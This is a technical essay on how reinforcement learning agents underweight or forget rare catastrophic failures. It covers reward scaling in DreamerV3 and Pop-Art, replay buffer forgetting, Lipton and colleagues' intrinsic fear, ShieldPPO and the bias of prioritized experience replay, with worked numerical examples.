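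Using a divisor that rare outliers don't affect avoids this shrinkage. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. DreamerV3 divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, averaged over time, and never lets the divisor fall below 1. For the risky action, both percentiles are +1, so the divisor is 1 and the failure keeps its full size. If failures make up more than 5% of returns, the 5th percentile becomes a failure, and the divisor rises to about 10,000 and shrinks the failures again.

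### Rescaling what the critic predicts

A critic can also learn from rescaled targets and convert its predictions back to the original units. This preserves the average if the conversion is linear, but generally not otherwise.

Pop-Art, introduced by van Hasselt and colleagues, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets Y and trains the network to predict (Y − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the last layer so that the predictions stay the same on the original scale. If each new target has a weight of β in the running statistics, a normalized target never exceeds √((1 − β)/β) in absolute value. With β = 1/N, this is √(N − 1), the same limit as for standardized advantages. Unlike with standardized advantages, the learner converts its predictions back to the original scale, so the best prediction for the risky action is still −9.001. However, the network has to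 predict very precisely to tell the two actions apart, because with a standard deviation of 316, the gap between them is only about 0.03 in normalized units.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art on a stream of target integers that were all below 1,024, except for every thousandth one, which was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small learning rate to stay stable when the outliers appeared, so it learned the ordinary values slowly. Pop-Art worked with a learning rate ten times as large and had much lower error. But the outlier always came with its own distinctive input, so the network didn't have to average a rare loss with ordinary outcomes, as it would have to for the risky action. On Atari, Pop-Art without clipping did at least as well as clipped DQN on 32 of 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4%.

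Another approach compresses large values with a curve. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) used a function close to a square root. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards. Pohlen and colleagues proved that compression preserves the best policy if the environment is deterministic or the function is linear. Neither condition holds for the risky action. The critic averages the compressed outcomes, and when that average is converted back to the original scale, the action appears to be worth +0.49.

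DreamerV3's *symlog* function, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), compresses even more. It turns −10,000 into −9.2 and +1 into 0.69, and a critic trained on these values with a squared loss would rate the action at +0.98. For rewards and returns, which can be random, Hafner and colleagues instead use *two-hot* targets. The network assigns probabilities to a set of values spaced roughly exponentially, and each training target splits its weight between the two nearest values. The prediction is the average of the original, uncompressed values, weighted by these probabilities, so it can equal the true average of −9.001. The training gradient stays bounded because it depends on the probabilities and not on the size of the values.

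| Treatment of the risky action | Value after unlimited data |
|---|---|
| None | −9.001 |
| Rewards clipped at ±1 | +0.998 |
| TD errors clipped at ±1 | +0.999 |
| Square-root compression | +0.49 |
| Symlog with squared loss | +0.98 |
| Pop-Art | −9.001 |
| Two-hot targets | −9.001 |

With two-hot targets, the value estimate depends on small probabilities. If the network assigns failure a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the estimated value is about zero. The most extreme value in DreamerV3's range is about 485 million, so wrongly assigning it a probability of 1 in 10 million shifts the prediction by almost 50.

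These methods also perform unevenly outside DreamerV3. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added them to PPO in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. On Atari without reward clipping, symlog greatly improved performance, while two-hot targets hurt it in most tests. With all the techniques and no clipping, PPO performed slightly worse than it did with clipped rewards. Percentile scaling worked best alongside PPO's usual advantage standardization, but that standardization brings back the √(N − 1) limit. These benchmarks reward high scores and contain no rare, ruinous losses, so an agent can do well on them even with a method that would choose the risky action.

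### Keeping costs separate

A designer can also record failures as a separate cost of 0 or 1 and train a second critic to predict it. For the risky action, the reward critic learns 0.999 and the cost critic learns 0.001. Both train on targets of ordinary size. The learner then multiplies the predicted cost by the severity and subtracts it from the predicted reward, which gives 0.999 − 10,000 × 0.001 = −9.001. This also multiplies any error in the predicted failure probability by 10,000, and the result keeps its scale only if no later step standardizes it.

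Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues apply the idea to GRPO, which has no critic, in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). The designer sets a maximum rate for each kind of violation, and the algorithm raises that violation's weight, λ, while the rate exceeds that maximum. They found that adding weighted costs to the reward before standardizing distorts these weights. Each cost's effective weight becomes λ times the cost's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the combined signal, so changing one weight alters the influence of all the others. They instead standardize the reward and each cost separately, then combine them.

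Both versions started from a model that scored 0.651 out of 1 on real scenes in a driving benchmark. Combining before standardization raised the score to 0.743, and combining afterwards raised it to 0.774. The car stayed within the drivable area in 89% of scenes with the first version and 93% with the second. A PPO version with a learned critic scored lower on the real scenes (0.737) but higher on the synthetic ones (0.536 against 0.516).

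The method limits how often failures happen but does not measure how bad they are. In the driving experiments, the limit for each violation was 1%. An agent that always took the risky action would fail in 0.1% of trials, well below that limit, so the designer has to account for severity when setting the limit. Even a limit of 0.01% would allow the agent to take the risky action in a tenth of its trials.

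## Replay buffers and the forgetting of past catastrophes

Even if the training signal from a failure reaches the network undiminished, its effect may not last, because most learners eventually stop training on that failure. On-policy learners discard their data after each round of updates, and off-policy learners delete old transitions from the replay buffer to make room for new ones. After that, the network retains what it learned from the failure only if later training doesn't overwrite it.

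### The life of a transition in the buffer

DQN learns by Q-learning, which moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The target doesn't depend on the policy that chose the action a, so the algorithm can reuse transitions from old policies. DQN stores transitions in a first-in, first-out (FIFO) buffer, where each new transition replaces the oldest one once the buffer is full. For each update, the algorithm draws a batch uniformly at random.

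The usual settings are a buffer of one million transitions, batches of 32 and one update every four steps. A transition then stays in the buffer for a million steps, during which the algorithm makes 250,000 updates and eight million draws. Each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of picking that transition, so the network trains on it about eight times before the algorithm deletes it. The expected number of replays is the batch size times the number of updates per step, so a larger buffer only spreads the same eight replays over a longer period.

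These settings date from 2015 but are still common. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) reports that widely used implementations of popular algorithms, including DreamerV3, sample uniformly from a FIFO buffer of a million transitions. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that top-performing agents now commonly make four or more updates per step. With batches of 32, each transition is then replayed at least 128 times, but a million-transition buffer still discards it after a million steps.

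Uniform sampling also delays learning from new failures. Suppose the buffer is full of transitions without failures, and the agent starts taking the risky action at every step. One failure enters the buffer every 1,000 steps on average, but the network can't learn from these failures until a batch includes one. At the usual settings, this takes about 14,000 steps on average, during which the agent fails about 14 times. A larger buffer keeps failures for longer but increases this delay. With ten million slots, the delay is about 44,000 steps and 44 failures.

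### The forgetting cycle

Once the agent has learned to avoid the risky action, it produces few new failures to replace the old ones in the buffer. If it still chooses at random between the two actions in 1% of steps, a full buffer holds about 5,000 risky choices and five failures, and the chance that it holds no failures is only 0.7%. If the agent explores in 0.1% of steps, exploration causes fewer failures, but the buffer holds only about 500 risky choices and the chance that it holds no failures rises to 61%. When the buffer holds no failures, every risky choice in it has a reward of +1. The network learns that value, the agent returns to the risky action, and the next failure comes about 1,000 steps later.

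If the agent stops exploring, the buffer eventually contains no risky choices. Whether the agent then forgets depends on how it stores its estimates. In a table, each action in each state has its own entry, which changes only when the algorithm trains on that action in that state. A table can still lose a rare failure if the agent keeps trying the action, as in the earlier example where 66 successes undid one failure. In a network, updates for other states and actions also shift the estimate for the risky one, because they change shared parameters. While the buffer still contains failures, replaying them counteracts this drift. Once the algorithm has deleted them, the estimate can rise until the risky action looks best, and the agent takes it again.

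If an agent's replay buffer holds a million transitions, the agent may not relapse until a million steps after its last failure, so a shorter safety test could easily miss the relapse.

An unlimited buffer slows forgetting but doesn't rule it out. Lipton and colleagues point out that even if the algorithm samples uniformly from all past experience, states the policy no longer visits make up a shrinking share of the training data. At the usual batch size and update rate, the algorithm replays a failure from step 10,000 about 37 times by step one million and about 37 more times by step 100 million. Over the second period, the average gap between replays grows from 125,000 steps to 12.5 million.

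### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Between 2016 and 2018, Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two small environments. They designed the first, *Adventure Seeker*, to provoke forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1 and starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step is s, so it increases toward s = 1, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends.

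The best policy is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. A player who starts at 0.5 and always moves right collects about 37 points in 50 steps and then falls. A player who stays near 0.9 collects the same amount every 42 steps and can continue indefinitely.

The DQN, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, quickly learned a good policy that avoided the edge. As training continued, it collapsed into always moving right. The reward makes moving right better over most of the hill, so a network that no longer trains on falls can fit its data well by learning that right is always better.

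The other environment, Cart-Pole, is a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent can fail in four ways, because the pole can fall to either side and the cart can leave the screen at either end. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of catastrophes.

Lipton and colleagues tried replaying catastrophic states more often and found no improvement over the plain DQN. They report this in one sentence, without figures, so it is weak evidence against replaying catastrophes more often in general. The method may have failed because the agent learns directly from a catastrophic transition only the value of the final step, and it also needs accurate values for the earlier states to turn back before the catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues concluded that the learner seems to need the notion of a danger zone around the catastrophe.

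### Intrinsic fear

Their own remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to recognize this danger zone. It requires someone, or some automatic rule, to identify catastrophes after they happen. The algorithm works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the last k states before it into a danger buffer. The number k is the *fear radius*. Earlier states in the episode go into a safe buffer.
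2. After each step, it trains the second network, the fear model F, on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer. F(s) estimates the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within k steps.
3. It subtracts a penalty from the Q-learning target, which becomes r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′). The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from zero at the start of training.

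The danger buffer never deletes anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Half of the fear model's training data therefore always comes from danger states, even if the agent hasn't visited one in a long time.

This even split also distorts the probabilities. A state of average danger makes up the same share of both buffers, so the fear model rates its danger at 50% even if catastrophes follow only one visit in 1,000. The method also needs danger to be visible in the state. In the running example, both actions normally lead back to the same state, so the fear model gives them the same penalty.

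A penalty changes the objective, so the policy that is best with the penalty may earn less reward than the original best policy. Lipton and colleagues show that this loss is at most λε in average reward, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate and that the original best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. Under these assumptions, penalties lower the original best policy's average reward by at most λε. The new policy does at least as well as that after penalties, and its true reward is at least as high as its penalized reward because penalties only subtract.

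In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 2.5%. Above that, the loss it allows exceeds the whole range of rewards. Another theorem covers errors in the fear model, but it relies on a classification bound with a constant of 3,200. For a model of even moderate complexity, that bound is meaningless without millions of labelled states. Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes during training.

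In Lipton and colleagues' experiments with Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear and a fear radius of 5 stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the same radius gave erratic results, with some agents surviving for millions of steps and others failing often. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to avoid it. In the better runs, its predictions were often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a graded warning. Lipton and colleagues therefore raised the radius to 20, and intrinsic fear then far outperformed the plain DQN in Cart-Pole too. A designer who doesn't know how early a failure becomes unavoidable would have to find a suitable radius by trial and error, causing more catastrophes along the way.

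"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" also reports tests on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, they scored higher but had about the same catastrophe rate, perhaps because they traded lives for points. In Freeway, the plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. Since this DQN never learned the game, the difference reflects faster learning and not better retention.

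### Forgetting without a buffer

*Trial without Error* showed in 2017 that on-policy agents forget too, using the game Pong. The agent used A3C, an on-policy actor-critic method that updates the policy after every 20 steps. The overseers defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. An automated overseer blocked each attempt and penalized the agent for it.

After mastering the game, the agent still attempted the forbidden move about once in 100 episodes. This could have been ordinary exploration, because A3C samples its actions from the policy's probabilities. To test this, the team made the agent always take its most likely action, stopped learning by setting the learning rate to zero, or did both.

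| How the agent chose actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the policy | Continued | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the likeliest | Continued | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random from the policy | Stopped | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the likeliest | Stopped | 0 (0) |

Stopping learning reduced the rate by three quarters for the agent that chose at random, and to zero for the other agent. Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate. This may be because an agent without randomness doesn't try the forbidden move, and so gets no penalty for it, until the move has become its most likely action, at which point the agent makes it every time.

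After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that its policy network assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3, which also suggests forgetting. Some of this movement may not strictly be forgetting, because the agent also had a small entropy bonus, which raises the probability of rare actions. The safety problem is the same either way, because continued training undid what the agent had already learned. Freezing the policy prevented this, but a frozen policy can't learn anything new.

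### More recent tests

These experiments used small networks and simple games. The closest recent test studied changes in task instead of rare catastrophes. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four layouts, one after another, with 500,000 steps on each. They compared PPO, which keeps no old data, with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method with a FIFO buffer of a million transitions, and Drama, which learns a model of its environment.

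When the second task began, PPO and Drama quickly lost the ability to do the first. SAC kept that ability until around step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer had filled at step one million, and each new transition after that replaced one from the first task. Reversing the order of the tasks gave a similar pattern.

At step 1.25 million, a quarter of the data in SAC's buffer still came from the first task. A third task had started at step one million, so the deletion of old data may not be the only cause of the drop in performance. But if performance can begin to drop while old data still fill a quarter of the buffer, a few rare failures could lose their influence well before the buffer deletes them.

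The networks were large enough to do all four tasks, since all three methods did about as well when Nolle and colleagues mixed the tasks during training as when each task was trained alone. The team also tried to protect PPO from forgetting with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. The best of the settings tested reduced the average drop in success on earlier tasks by the end of training from 90 percentage points to 76.

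An agent can forget even within a single task, because its changing policy changes the data it learns from. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) reduces this forgetting with activation functions whose gradients are mostly zero, so that each update changes fewer of the network's other predictions. Language models also forget during reinforcement learning, and *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that replaying past successes reduced lasting losses in seven of eight settings.

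Recent work therefore supports the mechanism, including the link between deletion from the buffer and forgetting. It provides less evidence about how often a modern agent would repeat a real catastrophe, because Adventure Seeker was designed to make repeats hard to avoid and the parking tasks changed abruptly. An agent whose ordinary data contain many near misses might forget much more slowly.

### Larger buffers and older data

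The simplest way to keep failures for longer is to enlarge the buffer. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, measured how this affects ordinary performance. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 14 Atari games with three runs per game. They varied the number of stored transitions and the age of the oldest one, counted in updates since the agent collected it. The table gives the median change in score from the standard setting.

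| Buffer capacity | Oldest data 2.5 million updates old | Oldest data 250,000 updates old |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −78% | −70% |
| 316,000 | −74% | −57% |
| 1 million | −57% | 0 (standard) |
| 3.2 million | −17% | +13% |
| 10 million | +29% | +18% |

Larger buffers did better at either data age, and newer data did better at every capacity except the largest. Part of the benefit comes from additional experience, because all agents made the same number of updates, and filling a larger buffer with equally recent data meant playing many more steps between updates.

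The exception at ten million transitions came from *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two games in which rewards are rare and hard to find. Agents that sampled only from recent policies did much worse in these games, although fresher data still helped in most of the others. The decisive events in the two games are rewards rather than catastrophes, but the result shows the risk of choosing a buffer by its median score. A setting that improves most games can remove the data that matter in the few where important events are rare.

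Enlarging the buffer doesn't help every algorithm. With ten times the capacity and the same number of updates per step, Rainbow improved by 29% and the original DQN by 0.1%. Fedus and colleagues traced the difference to *n-step returns*, which add up the rewards from several steps before using the network's estimate for the rest.

These experiments measured scores, but *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) measured forgetting directly in Q-learning and found that it was high and unstable with small buffers. Larger buffers reduced it, but very large ones reintroduced outdated transitions, so intermediate sizes worked best.

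*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found that replaying a small share of old data was enough to keep an image classifier's internal features useful for old categories. Keeping its answers correct took much more, and the gap between features and answers closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. If the same is true of reinforcement learners, an agent with a small buffer could still represent a dangerous state distinctly but no longer choose the right action there.

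### Choosing what to keep

A fixed-size buffer can delete transitions selectively rather than always removing the oldest first. In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018), a simulated car learned to cross five kinds of road intersection, with 10,000 training transitions for each. The agent kept all five skills with an unlimited buffer, but with a first-in, first-out (FIFO) buffer of 1,000 transitions, it lost earlier skills as it learned new ones.

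Isele and Cosgun then added a long-term memory next to a small FIFO buffer and compared four rules for filling it:

- Keep the transitions with the largest TD errors.
- Keep those with the largest returns, positive or negative.
- Keep a random sample of everything so far.
- Keep transitions from as many different parts of the state space as possible.

The rules based on TD error and return failed to prevent forgetting, although they seem the most suitable for catastrophes. Isele and Cosgun explain that a memory should preserve what the network has learned, but a large TD error marks something it has yet to learn. Keeping only transitions with large returns omits the steps that led to those returns.

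Keeping a random sample of past transitions and keeping a set with broad coverage both prevented forgetting. *Reservoir sampling* keeps a random sample by giving every transition so far an equal chance of being in the memory. After t steps, a memory with M slots contains any given transition with probability M/t. The memory therefore retains many transitions from a task that took up a fifth of training, but it is likely to lose any single event. With a million slots, each early failure has a 1% chance of still being in the memory after 100 million steps. If there were ten such failures, the chance that all of them are gone is about 90%.

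Coverage is more promising for rare events because it discards transitions with many close neighbours in memory and favours unusual ones. Isele and Cosgun tested this by training an agent for 2,000 steps on right turns and then 25,000 on a six-lane crossing. Both rules did equally well on the crossing, but coverage better preserved performance on the right turn. But it needs a good measure of distance between states. In a test with handwritten digits, where such a measure was hard to choose, coverage did worse than usual and the TD-error rule did relatively well.

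de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, give a closer view of the forgetting itself. Their agent learned to swing up a pendulum and balance it, using a FIFO buffer of 10,000 transitions, or 50 episodes. After 100 episodes it could swing the pendulum up in either direction. It came to favour one direction, exploration declined, and by episode 390 it had lost the other. The preferred direction then switched several times. By episode 507, the agent could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

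Reservoir sampling with the same 10,000 slots prevented this and worked as well as storing everything. But a small first-in, first-out (FIFO) buffer, which keeps only recent data, did better than any alternative on a task that involved moving a steel ball with electromagnets. That task demands very precise estimates in the states the agent currently visits, and old data from other states take up some of the network's capacity. When the controller had to act four times as often, the ranking reversed and FIFO became the worst method. On six more complex simulated robots, where exploration stayed constant, the choice of which data to keep made less difference.

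For rare failures, the most important finding is about deletion by TD error, which removes the transitions that the network predicts best. De Bruin and colleagues point out that if those predictions later get worse, the deleted data can't be recovered. Suppose stepping off a cliff always gives a reward of -10,000. Once the network has learned to predict this, the transition's TD error is near zero, so the algorithm deletes it.

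When the outcome is random, the same rule has the opposite effect. If the network correctly values the risky action at −9, a success has a TD error of +10 and a failure has one of about −9,991. The buffer keeps failures and discards successes, so the network learns to value the action far too low. Random noise causes a similar bias. In the pendulum task, de Bruin and colleagues found slightly noisier measurements in training batches when they kept the transitions with the largest TD errors than when they kept those with the most exploration.

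### A protected buffer for failures

Another option is to store failures in their own buffer, where ordinary data can't push them out, and to draw a fixed share of every batch from it. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) does this with successes. Its robot succeeded in only 2–5% of its early attempts, so failures would have dominated the training data. The system stored successful episodes in a second buffer and drew 20% of each batch from it.

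The fixed share keeps failures in the training data but exaggerates how often they happen. Suppose 20% of each batch consists of failures, and the rest comes from an agent that takes the risky action half the time. Failures then make up about a third of the risky choices in the batch, and the network learns a value of about −3,300 instead of −9. The agent still makes the right decision, but if the loss were only 500, the network would learn about −170 instead of +0.5, and the agent would wrongly reject the action. The distortion grows as the agent stops taking the risky action, because successes disappear from the ordinary data and the estimate approaches the full loss. A designer who knows or can estimate the true failure rate can correct this with importance weights.

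There is some direct evidence that protected data help with safety. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to avoid unsafe states under many conditions, using a rehearsal buffer alongside a method for finding new conditions. Without the buffer, training became unstable and the policy failed on more of the conditions it had already learned to handle.

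Besides the failures themselves, it seems sensible to store the steps before each one and similar situations that ended safely, given that Lipton and colleagues tried sampling catastrophic states more often and it failed. *Endpoint Replay* compressed the buffer into a small store of recent data and a set of representative older transitions. On a pinball task, it performed as well as a much larger buffer while using a fiftieth of the storage, but a set chosen to represent typical data could easily leave out a single failure.

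### A permanent table of mistakes

All these methods still rely on the network to turn stored failures into safe behaviour. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) avoids this by storing mistakes outside the network. Its algorithm, ShieldPPO, adds to PPO a table of catastrophic actions and the states in which they were taken. Once a state and action are recorded, the algorithm sets that action's probability in that state to zero and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one, so the agent can't repeat the mistake however the network changes.

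The team tested ShieldPPO in LavaGrid, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal. In about 94% of episodes the grid is safe. In the rest, one or more tiles contain lava, and stepping on one ends the episode with a reward of −1,000. Reaching the goal earns +10. The agent can't see the lava but receives a code for the current layout.

ShieldPPO was the only method to reach the best policy in the main test, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO usually learned to stand still, as did a risk-averse method, which had even fewer accidents as a result. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that PPO learned not to move because of repeated large penalties. When ten agents shared one table, so that each mistake counted for all of them, they reached the best policy about ten times as fast as with separate tables.

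LavaGrid suits a table unusually well because its design prevents agents from generalizing between layouts, so they must memorize each mistake separately. The method also assumes that states are discrete, that all the mistakes fit in memory, and that the agent learns exactly which action caused the failure. In a continuous environment, the agent almost never returns to the same state, so a table would block almost no actions. A neural network could generalize from the recorded mistakes to similar ones, but as Shperberg and colleagues note, it could also block safe actions or let the agent repeat old mistakes. They suggest using a table for known mistakes and a network for similar cases.

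The table also doesn't account for chance, because it classifies each action as either catastrophic or safe, while the risky action is catastrophic only once in 1,000 trials. ShieldPPO would ban that action for good after the first failure. The ban is correct when the loss is 10,000, but when the loss is 500, it makes the hot stove effect permanent.

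## Prioritized replay of surprising transitions

A protected buffer reserves space for failures so that they stay in the training data. Prioritized replay changes only how often the algorithm draws each stored transition. It draws transitions with large TD errors more often, on the assumption that the network can learn most from outcomes it predicted badly. Nobody has to label catastrophes, because an unexpected loss of 10,000 produces a very large error.

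### The algorithm

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, added this idea to DQN. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It stores each new transition with the highest priority in the buffer, so that the network will probably train on it soon.
2. Every four steps it draws a batch of 32. If transition i has priority pᵢ, the chance of drawing it is P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α.
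3. It calculates the TD error δᵢ of each transition in the batch and multiplies the resulting update by a correction weight, wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. It then divides all the weights by the largest one, so that they can only shrink an update.
4. It sets the priority of each transition in the batch to |δᵢ| + ε. The small constant ε keeps every transition's chance above zero.

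The exponent α controls how strongly priorities affect sampling. At α = 0 the algorithm samples uniformly, and at α = 1 it samples in proportion to the error. The exponent β controls how much the weights correct for this uneven sampling, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. Schaul and colleagues set α to 0.6 and raised β steadily from 0.4 to 1 during training. They reasoned that bias matters most near the end, because the policy and the targets keep changing before then. The formulas are still in use, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts them to language models.

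Suppose the buffer holds a million transitions with errors of about 1 and one failure with an error of 10,001. Uniform replay draws the failure about once every 125,000 steps. At α = 0.6, prioritized replay draws it about 250 times as often, or roughly once every 500 steps.

A rank-based variant sorts transitions by the size of their errors and sets each priority to 1/rank, so only the order matters. With α = 0.7, the setting Schaul and colleagues chose for this variant, the top-ranked transition in a buffer of a million is sampled about once every 26 steps, whether its error is 10 or 10,000.

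### The original experiments

Schaul and colleagues first tested prioritized replay on a toy problem called Blind Cliffwalk. The agent passes through a row of n states, each with one right and one wrong action. A wrong action ends the episode, and only a perfect run earns a reward, of 1. They filled the buffer with every possible sequence of actions, so with 16 states it held 131,070 transitions, exactly one of them rewarded. They then counted the updates that Q-learning needed to find the correct values. Replaying the transition with the largest error took far fewer updates than uniform replay, as did both randomized variants. Wrong actions carry no penalty beyond ending the episode, so this is a test of finding a rare reward.

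On Atari, DQN with rank-based priorities outperformed DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%. For Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, proportional priorities raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%. Each score came from a single training run. These agents also kept DQN's clipping of rewards and TD errors, which prevented any loss from appearing severe. Schaul and colleagues suspected that the clipping explained why rank-based and proportional priorities performed so similarly.

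Their experiment on handwritten digits is closer to the problem of rare events. They removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 and then tested the classifier on a balanced set. Prioritized sampling without correction weights led to fewer mistakes than uniform sampling. It came close to the results of a classifier that gave the rare digits 100 times the weight, even though it used no information about which digits were rare. But the risky action's outcome is random, while a digit's label is not. Overrepresenting the rare digits also helped the classifier on the balanced test, and the agent gets no such benefit from overrepresenting the rare outcome.

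### What happens to a rare failure

Suppose an action always leads to a failure, such as stepping off a cliff, with a loss of 10,000. The table entry for this action starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, there are no correction weights, and all other errors stay around 1. In the million steps before the buffer deletes the transition, uniform replay uses it about eight times and leaves an error of about 4,300. Prioritized replay uses it about 77 times and reduces the error to about 3. Half of those replays happen in the first 80,000 steps, because each one reduces the error and therefore the transition's priority.

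This is efficient, but the network may still forget the failure. Once the network predicts the failure well, the algorithm almost stops replaying it, even though those replays may be keeping the prediction accurate. If the prediction gets worse, the algorithm won't raise the transition's priority until it next draws the transition, because it recalculates priorities only for transitions in the current batch. Suppose the agent steps off the cliff again after the network has learned to predict the loss, and the first replay records an error of 0.01. The algorithm will then draw this transition about 0.5 times on average in the next million steps, so there is a 60% chance that it deletes the transition without replaying it again, however wrong the prediction has become.

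Schaul and colleagues described a possible remedy, a *staleness bonus* that raises a transition's priority the longer it goes without being replayed. This would guarantee that the algorithm revisits every transition from time to time while it remains in the buffer.

They also described adding a transition's error to the priority of the transition before it, so that replay works backwards from a surprising outcome. This might help an agent that needs to turn back several steps before a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues had replayed catastrophic states more often without success, but a state's TD error doesn't show how many earlier steps need correcting. Another suggestion would work against safety by giving better-than-expected outcomes higher priority than equally large disappointments. Preliminary experiments with this were inconclusive.

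When the failure is random, its error persists even after the network has learned the correct value of the risky action. At α = 0.6, the algorithm keeps drawing each failure about 63 times as often as each success. The size of the error doesn't distinguish an outcome the network hasn't learned yet from one that nobody could predict. Schaul and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but worked mostly in environments with little randomness.

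### How sampling changes the estimate

Extra replays of a random failure also change the value that the network learns. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, worked out by how much. They proved that sampling by priority has the same average effect as sampling uniformly and minimizing a different loss. If the original loss is |δ|^τ, up to a constant factor, the equivalent one is

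|δ|^(τ + α − αβ)

A squared loss has τ = 2 and is minimized by the mean. With α = 0.6 and no correction weights, the power becomes 2.6, which gives outliers more influence. This happens because each replay under a squared loss moves the estimate by an amount proportional to δ. If the algorithm also chooses transitions in proportion to |δ|^0.6, each transition's total effect on the estimate is proportional to |δ|^1.6.

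For the risky action, the estimate q settles where the pulls of successes and failures balance:

0.999 × (1 − q)^1.6 = 0.001 × (10,000 + q)^1.6

Taking both sides to the power 1/1.6 gives

(1 − q) / (10,000 + q) = (0.001/0.999)^0.625 ≈ 0.0133

and so q ≈ −131. The true value is −9. At this point failures make up 1.3% of the risky choices in the batches instead of 0.1%, and collecting more data won't correct the estimate.

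Rank-based sampling without correction is more biased here, although Schaul and colleagues expected it to be more robust to outliers. In a buffer of a million risky choices with 1,000 failures, the failures take the top 1,000 ranks. At α = 0.7, they make up about 11% of draws, and the estimate is about −1,140.

With β = 1, the power in the equivalent loss returns to 2 and the estimate to −9. The average update points in the same direction as under uniform replay, so prioritization changes only the speed and noise of learning. Near the correct value, the algorithm draws each failure about 59 times as often as uniform replay does and gives it 1/59 of the weight, so the network takes many moderate steps instead of an occasional huge one. Before the algorithm rescales the weights, the standard deviation of a single update is about 42, down from 316 under uniform replay.

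This reduces only the noise from drawing batches and can't make up for failures missing from the buffer.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that another combination reduces this noise as far as possible. The algorithm samples in proportion to the error (α = 1) but minimizes the absolute error |δ|, so each step has the same size and only its sign varies. The average update again matches that of a squared loss under uniform sampling. For the risky action, the standard deviation falls to about 20.

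For practical use, they recommended a compromise called LAP, which uses the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 and gives every transition a priority of at least 1. This removes the bias towards outliers, but with α below 1 it leaves a bias towards the median. At α = 0.6, LAP gives the risky action a value of +0.75, so the agent would choose it. Ordinary prioritized replay with TD errors clipped at ±1 and no correction weights has the same problem and gives the action a value of +0.58.

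### Accuracy or caution

Without full correction, a squared loss makes the agent overestimate the danger, so it rejects good actions as well as bad ones. It values the risky action at −131 and correctly avoids it by a wide margin, which might appeal to someone who cares mainly about avoiding catastrophes. But it also values the milder version, where a failure loses 500, at −5.6 instead of +0.5. If a failure loses 10,000, the action is worth taking when it fails less than once in about 10,000 trials, but the uncorrected agent rejects it unless it fails less than once in about 2.5 million.

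Raising β during training may not solve this. With Schaul and colleagues' settings, the estimate for the milder action would stay negative until about 70% of the way through training. By then, a mostly greedy agent may have almost no recent risky choices in its buffer.

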